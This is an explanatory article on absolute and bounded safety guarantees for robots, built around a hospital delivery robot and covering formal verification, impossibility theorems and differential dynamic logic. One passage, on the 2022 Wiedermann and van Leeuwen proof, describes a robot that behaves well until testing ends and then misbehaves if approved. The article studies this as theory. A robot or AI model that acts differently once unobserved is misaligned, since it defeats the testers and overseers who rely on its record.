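# Absolute and within-epsilon guarantees for the behaviour of physical robots

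## What a guarantee about a robot says

A robot senses its surroundings, computes what to do and then moves, often in places where people are moving too. The engineers who build robots, and the hospitals, employers and regulators who answer for their use, want to be able to claim that a robot will not do certain harmful things. A *guarantee* is a statement that a robot has some property under stated conditions, together with the evidence for that statement. Many of the techniques behind guarantees come from *formal methods*, a field of computer science in which people specify mathematically what a system must do and then prove that it does so. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) notes that chip designers use such proofs routinely.

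Guarantees are harder to give for robots than for ordinary software. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, explain that a programmer knows the machine on which ordinary software will run, while a robot's designer knows at best part of its environment. An *absolute guarantee* means that a property always holds in the world, without exception or error. No physical robot can have one, because no proof covers every way that floors, sensors and people may behave. Engineers can instead offer a *within-epsilon guarantee*, or bounded guarantee, which limits how large or how frequent departures from the property may be. The name comes from the Greek letter ε (epsilon), which mathematicians usually use for a small permitted error.

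For example, a wheeled hospital robot might carry medicines and linen between wards along corridors that patients, visitors and staff also use. It travels at 1 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and accelerates at up to 1 m/s². Its reaction time, between its sensors registering a person and its brakes acting, is 0.1 s. The people around it walk at up to 1.5 m/s. If the robot holds its speed during the reaction time, it covers 0.10 m before the brakes act and 0.25 m while braking, so it stops after 0.35 m and 0.6 s. In that time, a person walking towards it can cover 0.90 m. The robot and the person must therefore be at least 1.25 m apart when the sensors register the person if the robot is to be at rest when they meet. They need somewhat more distance if the robot speeds up during the reaction time.

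### The parts of a guarantee

A usable guarantee about a robot has five parts: a property, a model, operating conditions, a permitted error and evidence. A hospital would like to be told that "the robot never hits anyone", but that sentence leaves nearly all of this unspecified.

The property is what the robot must or must not do. "Hits" describes it poorly, because a visitor looking at a phone might walk into a robot that has stopped, and most people would not blame the robot. Roboticists therefore often aim for *passive safety*, the property that the robot is never moving when a collision happens. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a robot that must keep returning to two offices, never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and eventually reach the break room. Temporal logic,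 a notation for claims about sequences of events, can express all three demands using its operators for "always" and "eventually". The delivery robot needs an "eventually" as well as an "always", because a robot that never leaves its charging dock would avoid hitting anyone but make no deliveries.

A proof about a robot applies to a model, which is a mathematical description of the robot, the people and the surroundings. In the standard procedure described by Seshia and colleagues, a verification program takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to be checked. It returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample when the answer is no. For the delivery robot, the system model is a few equations containing the braking rate and the reaction time. The environment model has to include people, who are hard to model. In *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*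 (2020), Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues think it unrealistic to verify a complete system of robot and human, but they see a benefit in trying, because anyone who writes a formal model has to state their assumptions about the person, the robot and the place. One such assumption is that people move at 1.5 m/s. An engineer who tests the robot informally may never notice making it. Writing the equations requires a specific number, and a ward nurse can then object that the crash team runs.

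*Operating conditions* are the places, speeds, people and weather for which the guarantee is claimed. Russell and colleagues give the general form of a verification theorem as a conditional: if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the behaviour satisfies certain requirements. Outside those conditions, the theorem may be correct but useless. Conditions can also change over time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car with a million safe test miles, whose inferred failure rate may no longer hold if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. Kress-Gazit and colleagues expect a similar change in people near robots, who cut corners and leave less room as the machine becomes familiar. People in the corridor may therefore be more careful during the robot's first week, when data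 is collected, than in its sixth month.

The permitted error is a distance, a frequency or both. The evidence may be a proof, a set of measurements, a series of trials or a service record, and it must apply to the machine named in the guarantee. A proof about a method may not cover the robot on which the method is tested. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) prove limits on safety violations for a method of training robot controllers by trial and error, then run controllers trained with it on a humanoid robot and a small drone. They state that their practical implementation does not meet some of the theorem's assumptions. The demonstrations are still evidence, but of a different kind from the theorem.

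In absolute form, the delivery robot's guarantee is short:

> The robot is never moving when it touches a person.

In bounded form, with error figures chosen only for illustration, it becomes:

> When the robot travels at 1 m/s on the dry, level floors of the ward corridors, among people who walk at up to 1.5 m/s, it stays within 0.05 m of the position the model gives. Under the same conditions, the probability that the robot touches a person while it is moving is at most 1 in 1,000 per delivery mission. A proof about the model, measurements of the robot's motion and trial missions support these claims. The statistical method used to calculate the 1 in 1,000 bound gives a correct bound at least 95% of the time.

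An inspector can measure the floor, the speed and the braking distance, and a hospital can decide that 1 in 1,000 is too many.

### Verification and validation

Even if both forms of guarantee held, the hospital could still regret buying the robot, because the specification, the written statement of what the robot must do, could be wrong. *Verification* means establishing that a system meets its specification, and *validation* means checking whether the specification is the right one. Russell and colleagues, who call validation "validity", phrase the two questions as "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?"

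Formal verification is also limited because it checks a specification against a formal description of the system, as *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) notes, rather than against the physical machine. According to Russell and colleagues, a verified robot can still behave badly because the assumptions about its environment are false or because the requirement itself is a bad one. In their example of a bad requirement, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. The delivery robot has a similar problem. Passive safety permits it to stop across a ward doorway while a team with a resuscitation trolley is trying to get through, and a prover will report no fault because the robot is at rest as required.

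Mathematics is of little help in validating a specification, because "desirable" has no formal definition to check it against. Validation therefore means asking nurses, patients and porters, and watching what happens. Kress-Gazit and colleagues add that people must also perceive a robot as safe, which may require a considerably wider margin than physical safety does.

### Worst-case and probabilistic claims

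A *worst-case* claim covers every case the model allows. For the delivery robot, a worst-case proof would allow each person to walk in any direction, including straight at the robot, at any speed up to 1.5 m/s, and show that none of these movements leads to contact while the robot is moving. A *probabilistic* claim assigns probabilities to the cases and puts an upper bound on the chance of a violation. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) finds both approaches in research on robots near people, with some researchers modelling the human as an adversary and others as an agent with uncertain behaviour.

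*Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), ranks safety requirements by strength. A hard constraint must hold at all times, and a probabilistic constraint must hold with at least a stated probability. A soft constraint only adds a penalty to the robot's objective when the robot breaks it, so it gives the hospital no bound on violations.

A worst-case proof guarantees a robot's behaviour without exception, but only in situations that its model includes. If the model assumes that people move slower than 3 m/s, the proof does not cover a child who runs at that speed. A probabilistic claim can cover running children, provided that they appear in its data about as often as they do in the ward.

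The worst case can also be too wide. Seshia and colleagues warn that an environment model which admits too much behaviour produces so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. A robot designed for such a model would have to treat everybody within 1.25 m as about to walk into it, and would hardly move at visiting time. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a mixture of the two approaches, in which the model contains a set of possible behaviours for each person, each of which may be random, and the proof must succeed for every behaviour in the set.

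### The quantities called epsilon

The bounded guarantee contains a length and a probability, and the literature writes ε for both. In research on whether a simplified model behaves like the system it replaces, ε is usually a distance. *S^3* (2026) counts a system and its simplified copy as approximately matched only if corresponding states are at most ε apart. *Formally Verified C Code Generation from Hybrid Communicating Sequential Processes* (2024) covers *hybrid systems*, which are models that combine step-by-step computer decisions with continuous physical motion. It uses two tolerances, ε for the difference in observed values and h for the difference in timing. A timing error on a moving robot also produces an error in distance. If the brakes act 0.05 s late at 1 m/s, the robot travels 0.05 m further.

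This quantity is the *distance margin*, written d from here on. It is subtracted from the clearance proved for the modelled robot. Suppose a proof shows that the modelled robot always stops at least 0.10 m from a person. If the real robot stays within d = 0.05 m of the modelled one, it stops at least 0.05 m from the person. If the proved clearance were only 0.03 m, the real robot could touch the person.

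The *failure bound*, written ε, is the largest probability of violating the property. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) also uses ε for the tolerated probability that a controller breaks a constraint. Mestres and colleagues instead write δ for the failure bound and ε for a sampling error, while Brunke and colleagues use ε for the amount by which a robot may overstep a soft constraint. *ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting* (2025) works with a relation called ε-bisimulation, which is almost the name that the distance-based researchers use, but here ε is a difference between probabilities and no length is involved.

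The *numerical tolerance*, δ, belongs to the software that checks the proof. The equations of motion for a robot that steers contain sines and cosines, and no algorithm can decide every formula over the real numbers that contains the sine function. *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) makes the problem solvable by limiting the range of each variable and letting the program loosen the formulas slightly, so that "x = 0" becomes "x lies between −δ and δ". Such a program can check whether the modelled robot can reach a collision within a given number of steps, and it returns one of two answers. "Unsat" means that no collision is possible under the exact formulas. "δ-sat" means that a collision is possible under the loosened ones, so either the design is unsafe or a change of at most δ in the numbers would make it so.

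The program may therefore raise a false alarm over a near miss of half a millimetre, but it does not pass a modelled collision as safe. Gao and colleagues argue that such an alarm is still useful, since a system that a tiny disturbance makes unsafe is hardly safe in practice. However, δ does not measure how far the real robot strays from its model. That distance could be half a metre even when δ is 0.001.

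| Quantity | Symbol | What it limits | In the delivery robot's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance margin | d | Gap between real and modelled motion | 0.05 m |
| Failure bound | ε | Probability of violating the property | 1 in 1,000 per mission |
| Numerical tolerance | δ | Change that a checking program may make to the formulas | 0.001 per equation |
| Confidence level | 1−β | How often the method behind a bound yields a true one | 95% |

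The *confidence level* is a separate number because people estimate failure bounds from samples, which may be unrepresentative. *Data-Driven Scenario Optimization for Automated Controller Tuning with Probabilistic Performance Guarantees* (2020) distinguishes "two levels of probability". The inner claim is that violations occur at a rate of at most ε, and the outer claim is that the inner one is true with probability at least 1−β. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019), which applies the same mathematics to scheduling power stations, describes β as the risk of drawing a "bad" set of samples.

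If a hundred hospitals each test their own robot by the same 95% method and announce a bound, on average at least 95 of the bounds will be true. The false ones come from hospitals whose trials went well by chance, and those hospitals have no way of knowing this. The 95% therefore describes the reliability of the method, not the probability that a particular robot is safe, and raising the confidence level does not make the robot any safer.

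### Per encounter, per mission, per hour

A failure probability is meaningful only with a unit, such as per encounter, per mission or per day. Suppose the delivery robot's bound were 1 in 1,000 per encounter, and that it meets 20 people on a mission. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if each step in a chain goes wrong with probability at most ε, then all n steps go right with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. The bound therefore allows a failure probability of about 2% per mission. Fifty such missions a day make 1,000 encounters, for which the bound allows about a 63% chance of at least one failure.

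Published guarantees differ in the period their probability covers. The probabilistic constraint that Brunke and colleagues define applies to each time step separately, whereas the one in Mestres and colleagues' paper requires the robot to stay within the safe set for a whole episode with the stated probability. A five-minute mission in steps of 0.1 s has 3,000 steps. An allowed failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per step permits an average of three failures per mission, so it gives no useful bound on the probability of failure during the mission. A guarantee stated per hour has a different weakness, because the hours can include a night on the charger, when the robot meets nobody.

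### Four ways to get the evidence

Kress-Gazit and colleagues group the techniques for gaining confidence in a system into four approaches, ordered from most to least exhaustive. The less exhaustive approaches work on more complicated and realistic systems.

*Synthesis* generates the controller from the specification. The engineer writes down that the robot must never be moving at contact and must eventually deliver each load, and an algorithm constructs a controller that satisfies both requirements in the model. This approach takes the most computation and needs the coarsest model, which might represent the corridor as a row of squares, each free or occupied.

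*Formal verification at design time* starts from an existing controller. The verifier explores every behaviour of the model, or reasons from axioms, and produces a proof or a counterexample. For the delivery robot, a counterexample might be a visitor who steps out of a doorway 0.5 m ahead and walks towards the cabinet. The engineers could then lower the robot's speed near doors and run the verifier again.

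In *run-time monitoring*, a monitor compares sensor readings with the specification while the robot operates, and can shut the robot down or switch it to a safe mode. Seshia and colleagues want designers to choose assumptions that the robot can check efficiently as it works. Walking speed is well suited to such a check, but a wet floor may not be if the robot has no sensor for it. Detection can also come too late, for example when the monitor first detects a running person at half a metre.

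*Testing*, in simulation or in the building, can be used on the most complex systems, but it gives no formal guarantee that the specification holds. Manganaris and colleagues describe a form of testing called falsification, in which a program searches for inputs that make the robot break its specification. Finding such an input proves that the specification can be broken, but a search may miss one that exists. Tests can also compare the robot with its model, which Kress-Gazit and colleagues consider especially important when a guarantee depends on the model being correct.

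They conclude that no single technique is enough, and the delivery robot's bounded guarantee supports this. Its passive safety comes from a proof about the model, its 0.05 m figure from measurements on the machine, and its 1 in 1,000 figure from trials. A monitor has to check the 1.5 m/s figure for as long as the robot is in service.

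## What impossibility arguments rule out

Arguments against absolute guarantees for robots rule out different things. Theorems from computability theory, which studies what questions a computer program can answer, rule out a checker that can judge every possible robot. They don't rule out a guarantee for one particular robot, such as the hospital's delivery robot. Arguments about the physical world do rule out an absolute guarantee for that robot, because nobody has a complete model of the world, sensors detect only part of it, and a robot repeats each small risk millions of times.

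### A checker for every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result. It shows that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is *semantic* if it depends on a program's behaviour rather than on the wording of its code, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem applies to whether a control program will ever command full speed, but not to whether the program is shorter than 10,000 lines, which a computer can easily check from the text.

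No checker can read any control program and always report correctly whether it will ever command full speed. Suppose one could. An engineer could then take any unrelated program Q, such as a search for a number with some rare property, and write a control program that runs Q first and commands full speed once Q stops. This control program commands full speed if and only if Q stops, so the engineer could learn from the checker's report whether Q stops. Determining this for every program Q would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

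In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), Brcic and Yampolskiy call Rice's theorem an ideal tool for proving impossibility results, "within its assumptions". For robots, the most important assumption is that a checker must be right about every possible program, including programs nobody would put in a delivery robot.

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, applies the theorem to agents that have to follow rules. In each cycle of his model, an agent outputs an action and then receives a perception. Its *policy* computes the next action from the whole history of earlier actions and perceptions. Jilk defines a set of rules, which he calls a *deontology*, as a set of acceptable histories. He requires that some histories be unacceptable, since otherwise there is nothing to check, and that every acceptable history have an acceptable continuation.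 An agent complies if, after every acceptable history, its next action keeps the history acceptable. Jilk proves that no algorithm can decide for every agent whether it complies.

The proof constructs one policy that complies and one that does not. The compliant policy picks an acceptable continuation each time, which the second requirement makes possible. For the other policy, Jilk takes an unacceptable history, traces it back to the last point where it was still acceptable, and has the policy take the wrong action there. Compliance is therefore a non-trivial property of what the agent computes, so by Rice's theorem no general algorithm can decide whether an agent complies.

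The argument needs two small additions to Jilk's definitions. He requires an acceptable action for each possible next perception, but the agent acts before it perceives, so a single action must be acceptable whatever it perceives next. A computer must also be able to carry out the compliant policy. Both conditions hold for a rule such as "never command full speed", because a program that always outputs "stop" obeys it in any circumstances. The argument therefore still rules out a universal checker.

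Jilk himself says the theorem does not rule out a manual proof about a particular agent. An agent that never acts is easy to prove compliant. He expects proofs about more useful agents to be laborious, because developers must prove compliance again after every code change, and a proof about an agent that learns must cover every history it might learn from.

He also describes an arrangement that takes less work, a "deontological governor", which is a small program that receives the agent's perceptions, its past actions and the next action it proposes. The governor passes the action on if it conforms to the rules and substitutes a conforming action if it does not. Engineers can verify the governor once and install it as the last step before the motors, and the proof still holds after changes to the rest of the software. On the delivery robot, a governor could replace any command to keep moving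 with a command to brake whenever the scanner detects a person within the stopping separation. A program must be able to apply the rules, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the governor.

### Robots that run their own checker

Rice's theorem is about programs that take an input, compute and perhaps stop. A robot's control program loops for as long as the robot is on and must produce a command in every cycle. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, therefore build a separate model for robots. They ask whether an observer who can read a robot's program and watch it work can always tell whether the robot will follow a set of rules. In their model, robots repeat a cycle of sensing, planning and acting, and each cycle ends in finite time. A robot can read the program and internal state of any robot it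 is about to instruct, and programmers can combine parts of valid programs into new valid ones.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's first result assumes unlimited memory, which they acknowledge is too strong an assumption in practice. The argument starts with a control program that obeys the rules and a modified version that sometimes breaks them. A third program behaves like the obedient version but also runs 100 steps of an unrelated computation in every cycle. If that computation ever finishes, the robot switches to the version that sometimes breaks the rules. Determining whether this robot always obeys therefore requires determining whether the computation finishes, which no algorithm can do for every computation. The construction needs unlimited memory because the unrelated computation may require more and more of it.

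With finite memory, the side computation must either finish or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so the question has an answer that a program can find. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, note that the problem is decidable when finite-state machines describe both the robot's behaviour and the property. "Decidable" can still mean hopeless. A memory of 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a verifier has to exploit some structure in the design instead of listing states. (Models that include continuous motion can be undecidable again, a difficulty that researchers avoid by tolerating small errors.)

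The 2021 report's main result covers robots with limited memory, and its proof does not use the halting problem. Imagine that two delivery robots running the same program meet at a junction, where one can tell the other which way to turn. "Go left" is an acceptable instruction, but "go right" would send the other robot into a patient's bed. Suppose a checker small enough to run on a robot can always predict whether such an instruction will be acceptable. The sender uses the checker to predict whether a robot with the other robot's program would send an acceptable instruction here. If the answer is yes, the sender transmits "go right", and if the answer is no, it transmits "go left". Because both robots have the same program, the prediction also applies to the sender, so the checker is wrong in either case.

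This argument rules out any deterministic checker, even one that is not an algorithm, as long as the checker fits within the robot's own time and memory limits. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann drop that restriction only for robots with unlimited memory.

The 2022 paper replaces the exchange of instructions with a simpler model, in which a robot's behaviour is an endless stream of inputs and outputs. It proves a counterpart of Rice's theorem for this model, assuming that the robot is as powerful as a general computer with unlimited memory or can obtain results from one over a network. The theorem covers properties for which a violation is still a violation if the robot first stands idle for a while. A matching condition applies to robots that break a rule by standing idle. Passive safety is one of the properties covered, because hitting someone violates it whether the robot does so at once or after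 an hour at rest.

The same paper also proves that a verifier cannot always tell by testing whether a robot will behave well. The verifier has the robot's program, chooses its inputs, watches its responses for a finite time and must then answer yes or no. The robot in the proof behaves well until the verifier has finished. It then begins to misbehave if the verdict is yes and continues to behave well if the verdict is no, so either verdict is wrong. The robot does not need a powerful computer for this proof to work, but it must be able to find out that the test is over and what the verdict was.

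### What an engineer can still verify

None of these theorems rules out proving that a particular delivery robot satisfies a particular rule. Each assumes a checker that correctly answers yes or no for every robot in a very large class, then derives a contradiction from a robot built to defeat it. A manufacturer can write software that is easy to check, with no unrelated computation and no access to the checker. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann themselves suggest limiting the programs that robots may run, and in their 2022 paper they call for "correctness-by-construction", which means building in the required property from the start.

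The theorems also allow a checker that sometimes gives no answer. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann explicitly exclude "I don't know", but a practical verification tool can return it, and the hospital can refuse any robot for which it does. Such a tool would never approve a bad robot, but it would reject some good ones. It can reject many good designs, since even a tool that rejects everything meets this description.

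A hospital can also withhold the information that the proofs assume the robot has. A robot with limited memory cannot run a verifier that needs a bank of servers for a week, so it cannot work out the verdict and do the opposite. If the testers keep their verdict secret, the robot cannot react to it. Even with a secret verdict, a two-week trial would miss a program written to change its behaviour after 1,000 hours, but someone reading the code might find that instruction.

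The 2022 paper goes too far in concluding that the results rule out "ethical governors", programs that stop a robot from acting unethically while it is operating. The checker in the proofs must predict a robot's behaviour from its program. Jilk's governor instead compares the robot's proposed actions with the rules and blocks any that break them, which requires no such prediction. If a robot were programmed to do the opposite of what the governor permits, the governor would just replace its command. The theorems do rule out a governor that must predict the decisions of arbitrary robots, and no governor can apply undecidable rules.

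The 2021 report's lesson for ethics has a similar problem. The report recommends rules that leave no room for "meaningful alternative opinions" and gives the rules of chess as an example of good design. But it defines a property as non-trivial if a robot could either follow or violate it. A robot can make an illegal chess move, so the theorem still covers clear rules, whose advantage is that a governor can apply them.

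### Incomplete models and limited sensors

A proof about one delivery robot is still a proof about a model of it, which Jilk considers a far worse problem than computability. People care about consequences, and a rule about actions protects patients only if someone can use a model of the world to work out which motor commands lead to which outcomes. According to Jilk, physics and chemistry remain incomplete, and even complete theories would allow only limited prediction of chaotic systems, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity. Predicting how people respond to a robot would take psychological and sociological models, which are far less successful than physical ones. He concludes that absolute guarantees of good outcomes are impossible, and that even some confidence requires strong restrictions on what the agent can do and where it operates. Brcic and Yampolskiy report a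 more general theorem, from research on devices that observe, predict and control, that nothing inside the universe can model the whole universe.

The worst-case proof for the delivery robot can reach a true conclusion without a model of the whole universe, or even a complete model of the corridor, as long as real events stay within the model's limits. The proof allows each person to walk in any direction at up to 1.5 m/s, so it doesn't need to explain why a visitor turns round. Chaos also matters little, because the robot stops within 0.6 s.

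The proof cannot show that its assumptions will hold. Someone has to measure how fast people walk on the ward, and no number of measurements can rule out a faster person tomorrow. If a spilled drink halves the braking rate to 1 m/s², the separation the robot needs rises from 1.25 m to 2.25 m, and a robot that starts braking 1.25 m from a person is no longer safe. Engineers can add spilled drinks to the model, but an absolute guarantee would require certainty that they had added everything, which Jilk's argument rules out.

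Sensors impose another limit, which better software cannot remove. Suppose a linen trolley in the corridor blocks the robot's view. The readings are the same whether the space behind the trolley is empty or a nurse is crouching there, about to step out, so any controller must treat the two situations alike. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe the general principle that when different states of a system produce the same data, no amount of that data will identify the true state. They also cite a result from information theory that a controller can reduce the disorder in a system by no more than the amount of information it has observed.

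This can set a minimum for the failure bound ε. Suppose that on 1 in 500 occasions when the robot passes the trolley, someone steps out half a metre ahead and walks towards it, too close for it to stop from 1 m/s. If the robot always passes at that speed, no controller can bring the probability of contact below 0.002 per passage. If it turns back at random on a tenth of its trips, the minimum is still 0.0018 per trip. With one such trip per mission, the robot could not meet the bound of 1 in 1,000 used as an illustration earlier.

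The floor comes from the combination of the robot's sensors, its speed and the requirement that it make deliveries. A robot that stayed on its charging dock would avoid the problem. At 0.3 m/s the robot needs only 0.43 m of separation, so it could pass the trolley at that speed and still stop in time. The hospital could instead move the trolley or install a camera behind it. A faster processor in the same robot, travelling at the same speed, would not solve the problem.

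### A small risk many times over

Risk builds up over control steps as it does over encounters, and a robot takes far more steps. Suppose that the delivery robot's controller works in steps of 0.1 s, and that at each step there is a chance of 10⁻⁹, one in a billion, that the robot strays from its model by more than the distance margin d. A year of continuous running has about 3.16 × 10⁸ steps, so the expected number of steps on which this happens is

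10⁻⁹ × 3.16 × 10⁸ ≈ 0.32.

If the steps are independent, the probability that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(3.16 × 10⁸) ≈ 1 − e^(−0.32) ≈ 27%.

Over ten years the probability is about 96%. A hundred such robots would together exceed the margin about 32 times in a single year.

The 27% assumes that errors at different steps are independent, an assumption the expected number does not need. Errors on a real machine tend to come in runs, because a wheel that slips on a wet patch keeps slipping for several steps. If each departure lasted ten steps, the same expected number would come from about 0.03 separate events a year, and the chance of at least one would be about 3%. However the steps depend on each other, the chance cannot exceed the expected number, so it is at most about 32%.

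One argument against absolute guarantees is that if the steps are independent and the chance of an error at each one never falls below some fixed positive number, the probability of an error-free record shrinks towards zero as the robot keeps running. The weak point is the assumption that the chance is positive. Engineers often describe errors with a normal distribution, whose tails never reach zero, but a real machine's errors may be bounded. For example, the delivery robot's motors cannot throw it ten metres sideways in a tenth of a second. However, no physical law rules out an error larger than 0.05 m, since an ordinary skid can move the robot further than that.

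A robot can also exceed the margin without hitting anyone, because the proved clearance may be larger than the margin. Robots also run for a limited time. If the chance of exceeding the margin were about 3 × 10⁻¹³ per step, the probability of exceeding it at all during ten years of continuous running would stay below 1 in 1,000. Arithmetic does not rule out this bounded guarantee, although nobody could confirm so small a per-step chance by watching the robot.

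### The dispute over proofs about physical machines

Researchers in AI safety disagree about how far formal proof can overcome these obstacles. Some propose that dangerous machines, including drones and DNA synthesisers, should operate only with a mathematical proof of safety. Sceptics reply that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the physical machines now in use do not come with proofs that they will never cause harm, even though such proofs would be worth a great deal of money. Engineers who verify a spacecraft's software can rule out certain bugs, but the spacecraft can still crash because a transistor fails.

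The sceptics' best point is that a proof can't show that a physical robot matches the one it describes. If a hospital receives a flawless proof about its delivery robot, it still has to establish that the robot in the corridor has the same wiring and brakes as the one in the proof, and no manufacturing defect. Anyone with a computer can check the proof, but checking the robot requires access to its insides, and someone has to repeat the inspection as the parts wear.

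Advocates of proof answer that the halting problem is irrelevant because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. They also point out that engineers already rely on models of physical things. Bridge builders have equations, tables of material properties and known ranges within which these are valid, and most bridges stand for decades. A formal proof would let a buyer check that a design follows the rules without trusting the builder. A proof also doesn't have to simulate everything that might happen. For example, in the standard model of a mass on a frictionless spring, energy stays constant, and this alone limits how far the mass can travel.

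The bridge example is weaker than it looks because existing design rules work for engineers who want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall might be able to design one that satisfies every rule and still collapses. A real case from computing is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighbouring cells flip. A proof about the software would not cover this attack if it relied on a model in which memory always keeps what a program stores there.

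For the delivery robot, much of the disagreement is about how much speed and maintenance money to give up for a broader guarantee. If a sceptic objects that the brakes will wear, an advocate can prove the property for every braking rate down to 1.5 m/s², which increases the required separation from 1.25 m to about 1.58 m, and have a technician measure the brakes each month. The objection then applies only to brakes that fall below 1.5 m/s² between inspections. Each such change broadens the guarantee but makes the robot slower or more expensive to maintain, and some possibility always remains uncovered. Advocates accept this for physical breakdowns, where they hope to limit the probability of failure rather than reduce it to zero. Sceptics consider estimating failure rates a much more reasonable aim than proving perfect safety.

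The main remaining dispute is how to deal with people who try to cause a failure. A failure rate measured among ordinary visitors is weak evidence of how a robot will behave around a teenager who hides in doorways and jumps out at it. Dalrymple and colleagues make this point about AI systems in general: tests are likely to be inadequate when an opponent is looking for inputs that the testers missed. The advocates have the better argument on this point, because a worst-case proof covers the teenager as well as the visitors, provided that he moves no faster than 1.5 m/s and the robot detects him at the required separation. The sceptics can still reply that he may break the proof's assumptions by running or pouring water on the floor.

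### Jilk's objection to the language of certainty

Jilk wants researchers to stop using terms such as "guarantee", "ensure" and "prove" about the safety of general artificial intelligence, by which he means systems that can operate in any environment. He argues that perfect safety is unattainable and that measuring designs against it draws effort away from risks that people can reduce. He adds that a proof about a system's high-level decisions may cover only its intentions. He allows that the methods he criticises may be useful for narrow systems in restricted settings, a description that fits a delivery robot in a hospital corridor.

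His demand is justified when the words have no conditions attached. "Guaranteed never to hit a patient" does not belong in a sales brochure, because none of the available evidence could support it. But banning the words altogether would remove a distinction that the hospital needs. "The modelled robot is never moving when it touches a person" can be a theorem, which is certain given its assumptions, while "the real robot stays within 0.05 m of the model" is a measurement that further measurements may overturn. If the manufacturer had to describe both as grounds for confidence, the hospital could not tell which to check again after replacing the brakes.

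## Proofs about a model with room for error

Engineers can leave room for error in a proof about a modelled robot in two ways, both of which give theorems about the model rather than the physical machine. They can put physical errors, such as weak brakes or a misread position, into the model and prove the property for every error up to a stated size. They can also let the program that checks the proof loosen the model's formulas by a small numerical tolerance, δ, which makes some otherwise unanswerable questions answerable.

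### Safety and blame

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved safety properties for wheeled robots that drive forwards along curves. The obstacles in their models may move in any direction at any speed up to a known maximum, V. No robot can avoid every collision with such an obstacle, even by stopping. Mitsch and colleagues therefore change the safety property rather than assume that people behave sensibly, an assumption that would stop the theorem from applying near people who don't. They count a robot as safe if it can never be to blame for a collision.

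A robot that hits a wall is always to blame. When the obstacle can move too, blame depends on what the robot could see and how much room it left. The paper therefore defines four kinds of safety:

| Kind of safety | What the robot must do | What the proof assumes about people | Separation for the delivery robot at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Never touch an obstacle | They stand still | 0.41 m |
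| Passive | Never touch anyone while moving | Their top speed is known | 1.38 m |
| Passive friendly | Also leave people room to stop | Their braking rate and reaction time are known too | 2.51 m |
| Passive orientation | Never touch a visible person while moving, and be able to stop within the area it can see | Their top speed is known | 1.38 m from people it can see |

The passive friendly figure assumes, for illustration, that a walking person reacts within 0.5 s and slows down at 3 m/s².

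A passively safe robot may stop right in front of a porter who is pushing a bed and cannot stop in time. The robot is at rest when the bed hits it, so it has met its specification. A passive friendly robot keeps an extra distance of V²/(2b₀) + τV, where b₀ is the other party's braking rate and τ is their reaction time. If the porter needs 1 s to react and slows the bed at 1 m/s², the separation rises to about 4.0 m. The theorem shows that the porter can stop in time, so he is to blame if he doesn't. Even a passive friendly robot may stop across a ward doorway and block a resuscitation team, as long as the team has room to stop.

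Passive orientation safety is meant for robots whose sensors do not cover every direction. Under plain passive safety, a robot with someone close behind it may have to stop, even if its path leads away from that person. Under passive orientation safety, a person who was out of sight when the robot chose its path is to blame for a collision, as long as the robot stays within the area it could see. Staying within that area limits how sharply the robot may turn. With a 90-degree field of view, the delivery robot at 1 m/s may only take curves with a radius above about 0.26 m. The formula accounts for whether the person was visible but not why, so a nurse who steps out from behind a linen trolley would be to blame for the collision, a result few hospitals would accept.

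### A logic for decisions and motion

The proofs use *differential dynamic logic*, a language for stating and proving claims about hybrid systems. A model in this logic is a short program. Its instructions include assignments, tests, loops, and differential equations that describe how the robot moves until its next decision. The program can also give a variable an arbitrary value, so one proof covers every value.

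For the delivery robot, each pass through the program's main loop starts with a person taking any velocity up to 1.5 m/s. The robot then brakes, stays still if it has already stopped, or accelerates along a new curve. It may accelerate only if the nearest person is beyond a safe distance. Finally, the robot and the person move for at most 0.1 s. The loop may repeat any number of times.

In this logic, [program] P means that P holds after every possible run of the program, and ⟨program⟩ P means that P holds after at least one. The passive-safety theorem has this form:

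> If the robot starts at rest, then [program] (if the robot is moving, its distance from every person is greater than zero).

A run may end at any moment, so the theorem covers the whole motion. The passive friendly theorem also needs the ⟨program⟩ form to express that an oncoming person has some way to stop in time.

The model does not specify which permitted curve the robot takes, so the theorem covers any route-planning program that accelerates only when the test allows it. In the basic model, people change course only when the robot makes a decision, but Mitsch and colleagues also prove passive safety for people who can change course at any moment. The researchers treat the robot as a point and account for its size by enlarging the obstacles.

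### Deriving the passive-safety distance

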